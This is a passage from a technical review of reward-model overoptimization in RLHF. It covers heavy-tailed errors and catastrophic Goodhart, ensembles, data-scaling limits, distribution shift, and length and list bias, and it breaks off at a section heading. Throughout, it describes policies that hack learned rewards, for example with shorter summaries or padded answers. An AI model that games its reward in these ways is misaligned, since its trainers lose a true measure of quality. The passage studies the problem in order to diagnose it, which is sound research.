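Error that is independent of true reward, whatever its distribution, also cannot make best-of-n worse than picking a response at random. For any given error, a response with a higher true reward gets a higher proxy reward, so it is at least as likely to be selected. If best-of-n does worse than a random pick, the error must depend on the true reward.

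### Heavy tails and errors that depend on quality

Independent errors can still make true quality fall if their distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that large values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. When $n$ is small, the winner is usually a good response with a modest error. When $n$ is large, a few responses are likely to have enormous errors, and those responses are as likely to be poor as good, so the winner is about as good as an average response. Gui and colleagues simulated errors from several heavy-tailed Student's $t$ distributions. For the four with the heaviest tails, the true reward peaked and then declined as $n$ grew to 512.

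A KL penalty may not help in this situation. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the starting policy, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. To construct one, take a policy that behaves normally except that, with probability $1/t$, it gives a response whose proxy reward is above $t$. These responses add at least 1 or so to the average proxy reward, and the KL divergence is about

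$$\frac{1}{t}\,\log\frac{1/t}{P(U > t)}.$$

If $P(U>t)$ is $t^{-3}$, this comes to 0.014 for $t = 1{,}000$ and 0.0018 for $t = 10{,}000$, so the same gain in proxy reward requires less divergence as $t$ grows. For a standard normal distribution, the divergence at $t = 1{,}000$ would be about 500. If the true reward has a light tail, such a small divergence as in the heavy-tailed case can hardly change it, so nearly all of the gain in proxy reward is error. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. They prove that such policies exist, but training may never find one. According to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), this extreme outcome cannot occur under best-of-n for a broad class of heavy tails, because the proxy reward that best-of-n can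 reach grows only as a power of $\log n$.

Heavy tails are probably not the usual cause of the fall in true quality. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found roughly normal scores on text from a chat model. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores, but a policy that used the best one they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and an average proxy reward only 0.026 higher. They therefore suspect that errors that depend on quality caused the fall in the OpenAI simulation, though they note that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the ones they examined.

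Errors can depend on quality without favoring bad responses on average. In one of their examples, the true reward has a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exactly right for responses more than one standard deviation from the mean, and for the others it has a normal error with mean zero and variance 4. A proxy reward of 6 could come from a response six standard deviations above the mean, which is about a one-in-a-billion event, or from a middling response with an error of 5 or more, which is far more common. Selecting the highest scores therefore returns middling responses.

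Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, apply this idea to questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose the scores of right answers are normal with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers are normal with a lower mean $\mu_w$ but a larger standard deviation $\sigma_w$. The best right answer in a large sample scores about $\mu_c + \sigma_c\sqrt{2\log n}$ and the best wrong answer about $\mu_w + \sigma_w\sqrt{2\log n}$. The wrong answer catches up at a sample size $n^\star$ given approximately by

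$$\log n^\star = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^{2}.$$

If right answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones, and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, $n^\star$ is about 7. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25 instead, $n^\star$ is about 3,000. A modest difference in spread can therefore determine whether anyone observes the fall.

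The evidence from real reward models is mixed. Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often had larger variance, which they take as a sign that reward hacking may be frequent. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks and found poor performance among the highest-scoring responses in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in code generation. One of the six showed a clear rise and fall, peaking at $n = 2$. However, each prompt had only 32 responses, so a fall that starts at $n = 3{,}000$ would not have appeared.

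In another experiment by Gui and colleagues, a change of format may have caused at least part of a failure that seemed to come from missing information. One reward model showed no clear decline on mathematics problems when it received both the question and the answer. When it received only the answer, accuracy peaked at $n = 4$ and then fell by 6 percentage points by $n = 256$. The clear decline disappeared when they put a masked question in the usual place, which hid the same information but kept the format of the conversation.

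A falling true reward rules out only errors that are independent of quality and have light tails. The cause could still be estimation noise, as this report defines it, because a reward model trained on too few comparisons may make its largest errors on strange, bad responses, and more comparisons could correct them.

### Reward models that err together

If reward models make different errors, combining several models should cancel some of those errors. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this in a simulation like OpenAI's, with open models and a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters. They trained five proxies on identical comparisons, varying only the random seed, which set the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. They scored each response with the average of the five rewards, the lowest of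 them, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. They ran everything once with correct labels and once with 25% of the labels flipped.

Under best-of-n, the ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% with correct labels and 75% with flipped labels, compared with the average single reward model. With flipped labels, the gold reward still fell when the proxy was the plain average, but not when the proxy was the lowest reward or included the penalty. Under PPO, those two proxies prevented the fall only when combined with a small KL penalty.

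These results suggest that chance plays a part, since some of the single reward models led to a fall in true quality and others did not, even though they had learned from the same comparisons. Coste and colleagues also had trouble seeing any fall under best-of-n with correct labels, so they used flipped labels to make it visible when they reproduced OpenAI's curves. Wrong labels therefore made the fall worse in their setup, although OpenAI's experiments show that it can occur without them.

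Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preferences and other real labels. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds and turned each into five reward models. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out data, but they increasingly disagreed about a policy's responses as the policy was trained. Models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more, so some of their errors came from pretraining. On a summarization task, the best of 64 summaries beat the starting policy's in 85.3% of cases when selected with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining seed, and 90% with an ensemble from five.

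Some hacks survived even in the more varied ensembles. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies to write factually accurate summaries, every member of the ensemble led to shorter summaries with fewer numbers. If each reward model were equally likely to overrate or underrate such summaries by chance, all five would overrate them only about once in 32 tries. A summary that asserts less also has less to get wrong, so a reward for accuracy that ignores omissions will favor saying little. More labels of the same kind would not fix that, so this is a case of misspecification.

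Errors shared across an ensemble can still come from an accidental pattern in the labels, because the members differ in their seeds but learn from the same labels. In a task on helpful dialogue, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the data contained lists. After training, about half of responses contained lists, both for the ensemble and for three of its five members. This agreement makes an unlucky seed an unlikely cause, but the cause could still be an unlucky sample of comparisons.

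A better test would give each member its own sample of comparisons. Coste and colleagues decided against splitting their data because reward models trained on less data perform worse. Eisenstein and colleagues describe an earlier study by Bai and colleagues that split the data between two reward models, one to train the policy and one to evaluate it. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. Errors specific to one sample would produce such a gap, but a bias shared by both samples would not.

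An evaluator can also share the proxy's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues first judged the policies with a larger reward model trained on the same data as the proxy. When they used a separate language model as the judge, they found more cases in which quality fell with further optimization.

### How much more data can help

If the proxy is wrong because it has seen too few comparisons, the number of comparisons should limit how much true reward optimization can gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive such a limit. For $M$ comparisons and a maximum KL divergence of $K$, they find that the best achievable gain grows like

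$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}.$$

In their model, each possible response has an independent true reward from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. The starting policy chooses among the relevant responses without knowing their rewards. They prove that no method of using the comparisons can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

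One of the proof's two bounds on the gain comes from the KL divergence. If a distribution moves by a divergence of $K$, the new average of any quantity $f$ is at most $K + \log \mathbb{E}[e^f]$, where the expectation is under the original distribution. If $f$ is the reward minus its original average, multiplied by a positive number $t$, the last term is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ bounds the gain by $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$, which is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

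The other bound comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so choosing a response outside the data gains nothing on average. The most the policy can do is find the best of the roughly $2pM$ relevant responses in the data, which for normal rewards gains at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

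For example, let $\sigma = 1$, $p = 0.01$ and $M = 100{,}000$. Then $\log(1 + 2pM)$ is about 7.6. If the KL divergence is capped at 2, the gain is at most $\sqrt{4} = 2$, and more comparisons would not raise this limit. If it is capped at 10, the number of comparisons limits the gain instead, to $\sqrt{15.2}$, or about 3.9. Ten times as many comparisons would raise that limit only to about 4.45.

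To show that the limit is nearly achievable, Aouad and colleagues take about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compare every pair, which reveals their complete ranking. For large $M$ and $K$, picking the best relevant response then gives a gain within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ of the limit. The same approach works when some labels are randomly wrong, since a good response still wins most of its many comparisons.

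They tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached for any $n$ up to 8,192. They also tried policy tilting, which gives each sampled response a weight that grows exponentially with its proxy reward. With error-free labels, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold reward. With about a third of the labels wrong, the line explained 95% to 96%, though these tests covered only the two smaller proxies.

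The experiments support slow growth more firmly than they support the specific form $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\log M$ fits about as well, explaining 99.0% of the variation with error-free labels against 99.2% for $\sqrt{\log M}$. With noisy labels, the straight line fits slightly better. The square root has a clearer advantage for the larger proxies with error-free labels.

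The results with error-free labels also show that "too little data" can mean either that some labels are wrong or that the comparisons leave out most of the responses and prompts that matter. More comparisons help with both, so an improvement from more data does not show that label noise was the problem. In OpenAI's simulation, every label was correct, so label noise can't have been the problem. Aouad and colleagues increased $M$ by adding new prompts with 300 comparisons each, so their larger datasets also covered a wider range of prompts.

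An investigator can tell the two causes apart by comparing the effect of spending the same labeling budget on repeat labels for the old pairs with that of spending it on single labels for new pairs. If repeat labels help little and new pairs help a lot, limited coverage is the more likely cause.

Limited coverage lowers the peak but does not by itself explain the fall. In the proof, the proxy is the expected true reward given the comparisons. For a response that appears in no comparison, this is the average, however good the response looks. The policy's expected true reward equals its expected proxy reward, so optimizing the proxy cannot lower the expected true reward. An ordinary reward model, by contrast, gives some unfamiliar responses high scores without discounting them for uncertainty. Combined with limited coverage, this can make true reward fall, which may be why penalizing disagreement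 between reward models helped Coste and colleagues.

### What a gold reward model leaves out

In these simulations, the gold reward model is correct by definition, but it has faults of its own. In the riddle about holes and water, the best of 30,000 answers was about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's 0.48. Moving from the sponge to the pothole therefore counts as an improvement in the simulation, though a person would probably have considered it a failure. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup misses any mismatch between the labels and what people want. For the same reason, it can't show whether human annotators' biases cause reward hacking. One reward model's errors may also resemble another's more closely than they resemble human errors.

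Another limit of the study by Aouad and colleagues is that they never trained a policy. Best-of-n and tilting choose among responses that the starting policy already gives, and the best of 8,192 has a KL divergence of only about 8 from that policy. Some of Coste and colleagues' PPO runs went beyond 150, although they estimated the divergence differently. Training can reach responses that would never appear in a few thousand samples, and the formula may not hold there. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with trained policies and human preferences to future work.

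Gao and colleagues believe that distribution shift was the main cause of the fall they measured. Their experiments fit this view, since the labels were correct, the fall appeared under two very different optimizers, and it became milder with larger reward models and more comparisons. But a reward model too small to imitate the gold model, or trained on too few comparisons, could have scored poor responses highly even without a shift. To separate these explanations, they would have had to label responses from the optimized policy and compare the benefit with that of an equal number of new labels on ordinary responses.

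## Reward models retrained on the policy's own answers

If distribution shift explains a fall in true reward like the one OpenAI measured, the reward model was accurate on the responses it was trained on, and optimization moved the policy to responses where the reward model was inaccurate. In the strongest version of this explanation, distribution shift was the only problem, and the true reward would have kept rising if the same reward model had been trained on the same number of labels for the responses the policy moved to.

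High accuracy on the original responses can't rule out a reward model error that the policy later learns to exploit. Suppose the starting policy gives a useless answer once in 10,000 tries. The reward model overrates that answer by 5 points and scores everything else correctly, so its average error is only 0.0005. A test set of 1,000 comparisons would probably not include the answer. If the policy learns to give it every time, the average error rises to 5.

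Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows that under distribution shift, a reward model with a small training error can lead to a policy with a large regret. Regret is the amount of true reward that a policy loses compared with the best available policy.

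A short calculation shows where the guarantee fails. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy by the true reward $r$, and $\hat\pi$ the best by the learned reward $\hat r$. The learned reward rates $\hat\pi$ at least as highly as $\pi^*$, so any regret must come from errors on the responses of these two policies:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}|r - \hat r| + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}|r - \hat r|.$$

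If the average error on the training responses is $\delta$, and neither policy makes any response more than $C$ times as likely as it was among those responses, the regret is at most $2C\delta$. In the example, $C$ is 10,000 and the limit is 10 points, which is too loose to rule out the failure. Best-of-16 makes no response more than 16 times as likely, so the average error on its responses in the example is at most 0.008.

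More labels on the starting policy's responses may not solve the problem. Ackermann and colleagues point out that a reward model too simple to match the true reward everywhere will only fit the responses in its data as well as it can. Similarly, a straight line fitted to one side of a hill slopes upward however many points it is fitted to, so it can't predict the height of the other side. But if the reward model could represent the true reward exactly, unlimited labels would make it right everywhere, because a language model gives every possible response some probability. Distribution shift therefore causes errors when the reward model is too simple or has too little data.

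### Equal numbers of labels from two policies

The two runs in the relabeling test described earlier should differ only in whether the starting policy or the hacked policy wrote the labeled responses. The number of comparisons, the prompts, the labelers, the size of the reward model and the new policy's starting point should stay the same. If distribution shift contributed to the hack, the new policy should reach a higher true reward at the same KL divergence when the labels are on the hacked policy's responses.

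*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) comes close to this experiment. In iterated RLHF, developers repeatedly collect comparisons of the latest policy's responses, fit a new reward model to them and train the policy again. In this study, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labeled the comparisons. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models trained on those labels had 70 million. Each of the four rounds collected comparisons for 1,000 instructions. In the version closest to the ideal test, each proxy learned only from the newest comparisons, and each policy restarted from the original model. The first and last rounds therefore differed mainly in which policy had written the labeled responses.

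In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but in the fourth it stayed positive even at high divergence. The number of labels was the same, so this is good evidence that the source of the labels mattered, although it comes from only four random seeds.

Even with relabeling, some overoptimization remained in every version after four rounds, and most versions improved little after the third. Reward models with 160 million parameters did better, so limited capacity may explain part of what remained.

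Training on all the comparisons collected so far worked best, but by the fourth round it used four times as many labels. Without a reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons from the starting policy, the experiment can't separate the benefit of variety from that of quantity. Wolf and colleagues connect the result to OpenAI's finding that more data reduces overoptimization.

Another version kept the total at 1,000 but mixed comparisons from every round, and it did slightly better than using only the newest ones. This is surprising if the only problem is a lack of labels on the latest policy's responses. One possible reason is that a restarted policy writes ordinary responses again before it reaches unusual ones. Another is that both responses in a new comparison come from the same policy. If that policy always writes lists, every new comparison is between two lists, and the reward model gets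 no direct evidence about whether it overrates lists. Pairing the hacked policy's responses with the starting policy's would avoid this.

When Wolf and colleagues continued training the previous round's policy instead of restarting, its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, despite the new labels. They blame the policy's loss of entropy, meaning its responses had become too uniform for further optimization to work well. An investigator who relabeled a hacked policy's responses and continued the run might therefore see no recovery and wrongly reject shift as the cause.

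### Reweighting the old labels

Ackermann and colleagues tried to correct for shift without any new labels. They periodically refitted the reward model to the original comparisons, giving each pair of responses the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy and $\pi_1$ the starting one. A pair that has become twice as likely counts twice as much. In a toy problem with a very small reward model, this brought the policy close to the optimum in three stages, while ordinary PPO stalled. On a summarization task with a policy of 1 billion parameters, the share of summaries that a gold reward model preferred to the reference summaries rose from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6%, averaged over three seeds.

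The method also changes the KL penalty, which at each stage measures distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. An ablation with one seed separates the two changes:

| Training method | Win rate against reference summaries |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with optimizer state and value function reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the new KL reference | 67.5% |
| New KL reference and one refitted reward model | 68.6% |
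| New KL reference and two refitted reward models | 71.7% |

Changing the KL reference without changing the reward model added 7.9 points. Refitting the reward model added 1.1 to 4.2 points. In the runs with three seeds, the win rates had standard deviations of 1.7 to 2.9 points, so establishing an effect as small as that of refitting takes more than one seed.

It is also doubtful that the weights produced the extra gain. Exact weights vary too much to be practical, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001 in the language-model experiments. With that exponent alone, a pair that had become $e^{100}$ times as likely would count only about 10% more. Larger exponents, up to 0.03, gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.3%, with no clear trend. Ordinary PPO had a win rate of 64.4% in the same set of runs.

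A simpler possibility is that a refit helps because the new reward model doesn't share the errors that the policy has learned to exploit. This would fit with Coste and colleagues' finding that reward models trained on the same comparisons with different seeds can lead to different outcomes. The ablations don't test this explanation because they don't include a refit with all weights equal.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also reports a higher true reward when the reward model adapts to the policy's latest responses during PPO than when it stays fixed. This gain fits the shift explanation, but a proper test would again need a reward model given as much extra training on old responses.

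### Accuracy as the policy changes

If distribution shift causes a hack, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's answers should fall during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used an answer key to track a reward's accuracy on 25,600 answers that a 1.7-billion-parameter policy wrote during training. Over 100 steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the share of correct answers. The reward did not rise as the answers grew longer.

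A policy can therefore change without hacking its reward, but this one may not have changed much. In 57% of the groups of eight answers used for training, all eight were right or all eight were wrong, which gave the policy almost nothing to learn from.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites a case in which a reward model that scored individual reasoning steps became less accurate as reinforcement learning proceeded. It also reports that the share of wrong answers one verifier caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers became stronger.

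Those figures come from Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, who had 15 language models judge one another's solutions without an answer key. On mathematics problems, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. They compared the models on problems that every model had sometimes answered wrongly, so the stronger model's mistakes did not simply come from harder problems. The verifier and the stronger model are both Qwen models, which might have contributed to the gap, but nearly all the verifiers showed the same pattern.

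The weaker models often contradicted themselves or made other obvious errors, while the stronger models tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it, which made the result look sound. A verifier may therefore become less reliable as a policy improves, even if the policy never learns to exploit it.

However, Zhou and colleagues compared different models and did not train any of them against the verifier. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has directly measured, during reinforcement learning, how much tests on fixed answers understate exploitable errors. A lower catch rate also does not necessarily mean that more wrong answers get rewarded, because a stronger model may give fewer wrong answers. If the weaker model is right 50% of the time and the stronger one 90%, the verifier would accept wrong answers in 16% of all cases from the weaker model and about 8% from the stronger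 one. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring how often the verifier accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones, using the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

### When cautious training makes hacking worse

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that policies that began closer to the reward model's training data suffered more hacking damage, the opposite of what we would expect if shift causes hacking. They trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter model using direct preference optimization, which fits a policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. A coefficient $\beta$ determined how strongly each version stayed near its reference policy. They then trained each version against three reward models, using accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems as the measure of true performance. Their measure of cumulative hacking damage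 was 31.1 for the least conservative version, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most conservative.

Sahoo and colleagues' measurements don't support their conclusion that conservative training narrows the policy's responses and pushes them outside the reward model's training data. The most conservative version's responses were the closest to that data, with an average distance of about 0.163, compared with 0.175 for the least conservative. Entropy was almost the same in all three versions. The paper also claims to prove that entropy falls as $\beta$ rises, but its derivation gives the opposite result.

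The design does not isolate shift either. $\beta$ also set the strength of the KL penalty in the later training, so the versions differed in two ways. The reward models had learned general chat preferences, while the true reward was mathematical accuracy, so misspecification could have caused hacking in all three versions.

The damage figures are fragile because they depend on dividing the proxy and true rewards by their starting values. In the least conservative run, the difference between the two ratios reached about −3 million, which suggests a starting value near zero. Sahoo and colleagues counted only the periods when this difference was positive, although it was negative for most of the training. With only three settings of $\beta$, damage would rise with $\beta$ by chance one time in six. The study is a reason to test the assumption that conservative training is safer, but it is weak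 evidence about shift.

### What relabeling cannot repair

Relabeling can't correct for a labeler who prefers the wrong thing, such as the longer of two equally good answers. So even if relabeling works in a simulation with a gold reward model, it may not work with human annotators.

Adding new comparisons to the old ones increases both the quantity and the coverage of the data, so attributing a hack to distribution shift requires ruling out a shortage of labels. Suppose a hack appears when a reward model is trained on 10,000 comparisons of the starting policy's responses. The case for shift alone would be strong if the hack persisted with 100,000 such comparisons but disappeared with 10,000 that covered the hacked policy's responses. The hack would also have to stay absent as the new policy trained further, with new comparisons labeled whenever its responses shifted. That policy's true reward,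 measured independently of the labelers, should then match that of a policy trained directly on the true reward to the same KL divergence.

If the 100,000 ordinary comparisons also removed the hack, a shortage of data would be part of the explanation. If the hack remained after relabeling, the investigator would have to look at the reward model's capacity, the labelers and the optimizer. In OpenAI's simulation, adding ordinary comparisons made the fall milder, and in Wolf and colleagues' simulation, some overoptimization remained after relabeling. Shift probably contributed to both, but neither result shows that it was the only cause.

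## Longer and more formatted answers after training on human preferences

Models trained on human preferences are known to write longer answers, with more lists and bold text, that are not obviously better. The usual explanation is that labelers prefer long answers, so reward models reward length.

This explanation makes four claims, and each needs its own test:

- Annotators prefer the longer of two equally good answers. To test this, people can compare two versions of an answer that differ only in length.
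- The reward model overstates that preference. Scoring the same pairs with the reward model would show whether it does.
- The policy lengthens its answers because of how the reward model treats length. Testing this requires changing that treatment and retraining the policy.
- The added length is of little use. To check, someone has to shorten the trained policy's answers and find out whether readers lose anything.

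### What annotators and reward models prefer

Longer answers usually win in preference data. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that always picking the longer answer matched 55.7% of the human labels in WebGPT (long answers to open questions), 59.6% of the vote-based labels from Stack Exchange (a question-and-answer site), and 63.1% of the automatically generated labels in RLCD (dialogues). *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports that preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160 in data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from different models. The longer answers may have been better, so these results don't show that people like length for its own sake.

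Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) came closer to a proper test in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. Using RATE's double rewriting, they made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. So the reward model favored these features more than people did, but the average does not show the effect of length alone.

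The reward models strongly favored lists and disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the pairs that tested list formatting, so people liked lists too. The models disagreed with people more often about length, but that alone doesn't show that they overstated people's preference for length, because a model that chose at random would disagree half the time.

A reward model can also favor length more consistently than annotators do without any error in fitting. In the test data used in *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), annotators preferred the longer answer in 66% of pairs. Suppose a reward model could detect only which answer is longer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it should score the longer answer $\log(0.66/0.34)$, or about 0.66 points, higher. This difference matches the annotators' 66% rate, but the reward model ranks the longer answer first in every pair, so a policy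 trained on it would learn to write long answers.

The actual reward model agreed with annotators in 86.8% of the pairs where they preferred the longer answer, but in only 39.3% of those where they preferred the shorter one. It therefore chose the longer answer in about 78% of all pairs, while the annotators did so in 66%.

### How much of the reward gain came from length

Earlier researchers had noticed that answers grew longer, but had mostly dismissed this as an artifact of PPO. Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on the three datasets. They judged the answers with a set of language models that simulate human annotators, and these models may themselves favor long answers. Lengths are in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and win rates are against the starting model.

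| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain left within length bins | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with a reward for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Average length with a reward for length only | 118 | 252 | 98 |

To find out how much of the reward gain came from length, they sorted the answers into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much the average reward rose within each bin. On WebGPT, almost none of the gain remained. Few WebGPT bins contained answers from both before and after training, so they repeated the comparison with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the average length to 120 tokens. Even then, only 15% of the gain remained. The share was larger on Stack Exchange, perhaps partly because the starting model's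 answers were already close to the maximum length and had little room to grow.

These shares still don't measure the causal effect of length, because length is a result of training. Suppose a policy learns to add a helpful example that takes 60 tokens. Its answers move into bins for longer answers, and the method can attribute the reward for the example to length.

The reward for length only was

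$$1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{L} - 1\right|,$$

which is highest when an answer reaches a target length $L$. It produced nearly the same win rates as the learned reward models. A higher win rate is therefore weak evidence that a reward model has captured anything deeper than length.

However, the similar win rates do not show that the learned rewards worked by making answers longer. On WebGPT, the length-only policy wrote answers about half as long as ordinary PPO's and won almost as often. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave an average length of 141 tokens but a win rate of only 48%. Something besides length must have improved. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive text and so led the policy to write more descriptive answers. Without the penalty, the length-only policy's answers grew to 167 tokens, but its win rate fell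 to 53%. Training with a placebo reward would have shown whether PPO can raise the win rate regardless of what the reward measures.

### Changing the training and the data

Singhal and colleagues then tried to stop answers from getting longer by changing PPO. On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards cut the average length from 230 tokens to 128, and the resulting answers won 49% of comparisons with answers from ordinary PPO. Removing about 100 of the 130 tokens that PPO had added therefore made little difference to the judge's preferences. On the other two datasets, rescaling shortened the answers only slightly and made them significantly worse. A length penalty made training fail on two of the three datasets. Such penalties can also have side effects, which a later case examines. In every successful run, answers were still longer than the starting model's.

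Changing the preference data had a larger effect in one case. Singhal and colleagues removed preference pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at every size of length difference. On Stack Exchange, the average correlation between length and reward among answers to the same question fell from 0.55 to −0.09. A policy trained with the new reward model wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's, and beat ordinary PPO 57% of the time. This is good evidence that the length imbalance in the data caused the longer answers. The evidence would have been stronger with a control that removed the same number of pairs at random.

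The same change worked less well elsewhere. On WebGPT, it removed the correlation but left the reward model with an accuracy of 52.6%, barely better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Balancing the number of wins may not be enough if the pairs where the longer answer wins are easier to learn from. Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward models during training and found that the most confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favored the longer answer.

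They also trained a reward model for harmlessness, which tended to score shorter answers higher. PPO with this reward did not make answers longer, so PPO alone is not enough to cause the growth in length in this setup. In other setups, however, the loss function can lengthen answers even when the reward ignores length, as a later case shows.

### Reward models with length taken out

Chen and colleagues tried to separate length from quality inside the reward model. Their model, ODIN, gives each answer two scores, a quality score $r^Q$ and a length score $r^L$, and fits their sum to the annotators' choices. An extra term in the loss,

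$$\big|\rho(r^Q, \text{length})\big| - \rho(r^L, \text{length}),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation within a batch, pushes the quality score to be uncorrelated with length and the length score to follow it. A further term keeps the two scores from relying on the same internal features. Policy training then uses only the quality score.

With ODIN, the correlation between reward and length fell to −0.03, while accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.2%. But ODIN agreed with annotators on only 45.4% of the pairs where they preferred the shorter answer, up from 39.3%. So a near-zero correlation across a whole dataset doesn't guarantee that a reward model is neutral about length when it compares two answers to the same prompt. Some of the remaining errors may come from pairs that are hard to judge.

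Chen and colleagues trained many policies with different settings and compared the best ones at each average length. At about 210 tokens and above, policies trained with ODIN scored higher than those trained with an ordinary reward model, even when a length penalty was added to the ordinary model. In a study with eight students, raters also preferred ODIN's policies when average lengths were similar. Because this comparison holds length roughly fixed, it shows that removing the length score improved other aspects of the answers. It does not measure how much of the original growth in length the reward model had caused.

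The training algorithm's settings also affected length. With the same ordinary reward model, reusing more answers from an older version of the policy tended to make answers longer. A reward model's bias may therefore explain why answers grow, while the optimizer influences how much.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) also reports better results from training the reward model to ignore length than from adding a length penalty to an ordinary one. A penalty that subtracts a fixed amount per token and ODIN's correlation term both treat the relation between length and reward as linear. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict a reward model's score from length alone, and it learned a curve. The reward rose steeply and almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then became much flatter and in some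 cases fell slightly.

A constant penalty large enough to correct the steep part would therefore be too large for long answers. But some of the steep part may not be bias, because a ten-token answer often leaves out something the reader needs. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people's real preferences may depend on length.

They then retrained the reward model so that its scores no longer followed the curve. The original had chosen the longer answer in about 65% of test pairs and the corrected one chose it in about 57%, close to the annotators' 58%. To see the effect on a policy, they took 8,000 pairs of answers and let each reward model pick the winners. They trained a policy on each set of labels using direct preference optimization (DPO). The results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model were:

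| Reward model that picked the winners | Average length in tokens | Win rate over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 254 | 61.7% |
| With a length penalty | 227 | 62.9% |
| ODIN | 244 | 63.2% |
| Corrected for the curve | 174 | 67.3% |

The answers and the training method were the same in each run, so the difference in length came from the reward model's labels, unless it was an accident of a single training run. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model showed a similar drop, from 267 tokens to 189, which makes an accident less likely. The correction may still have changed more than how the reward model scores length.

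### Longer answers without a separate reward model

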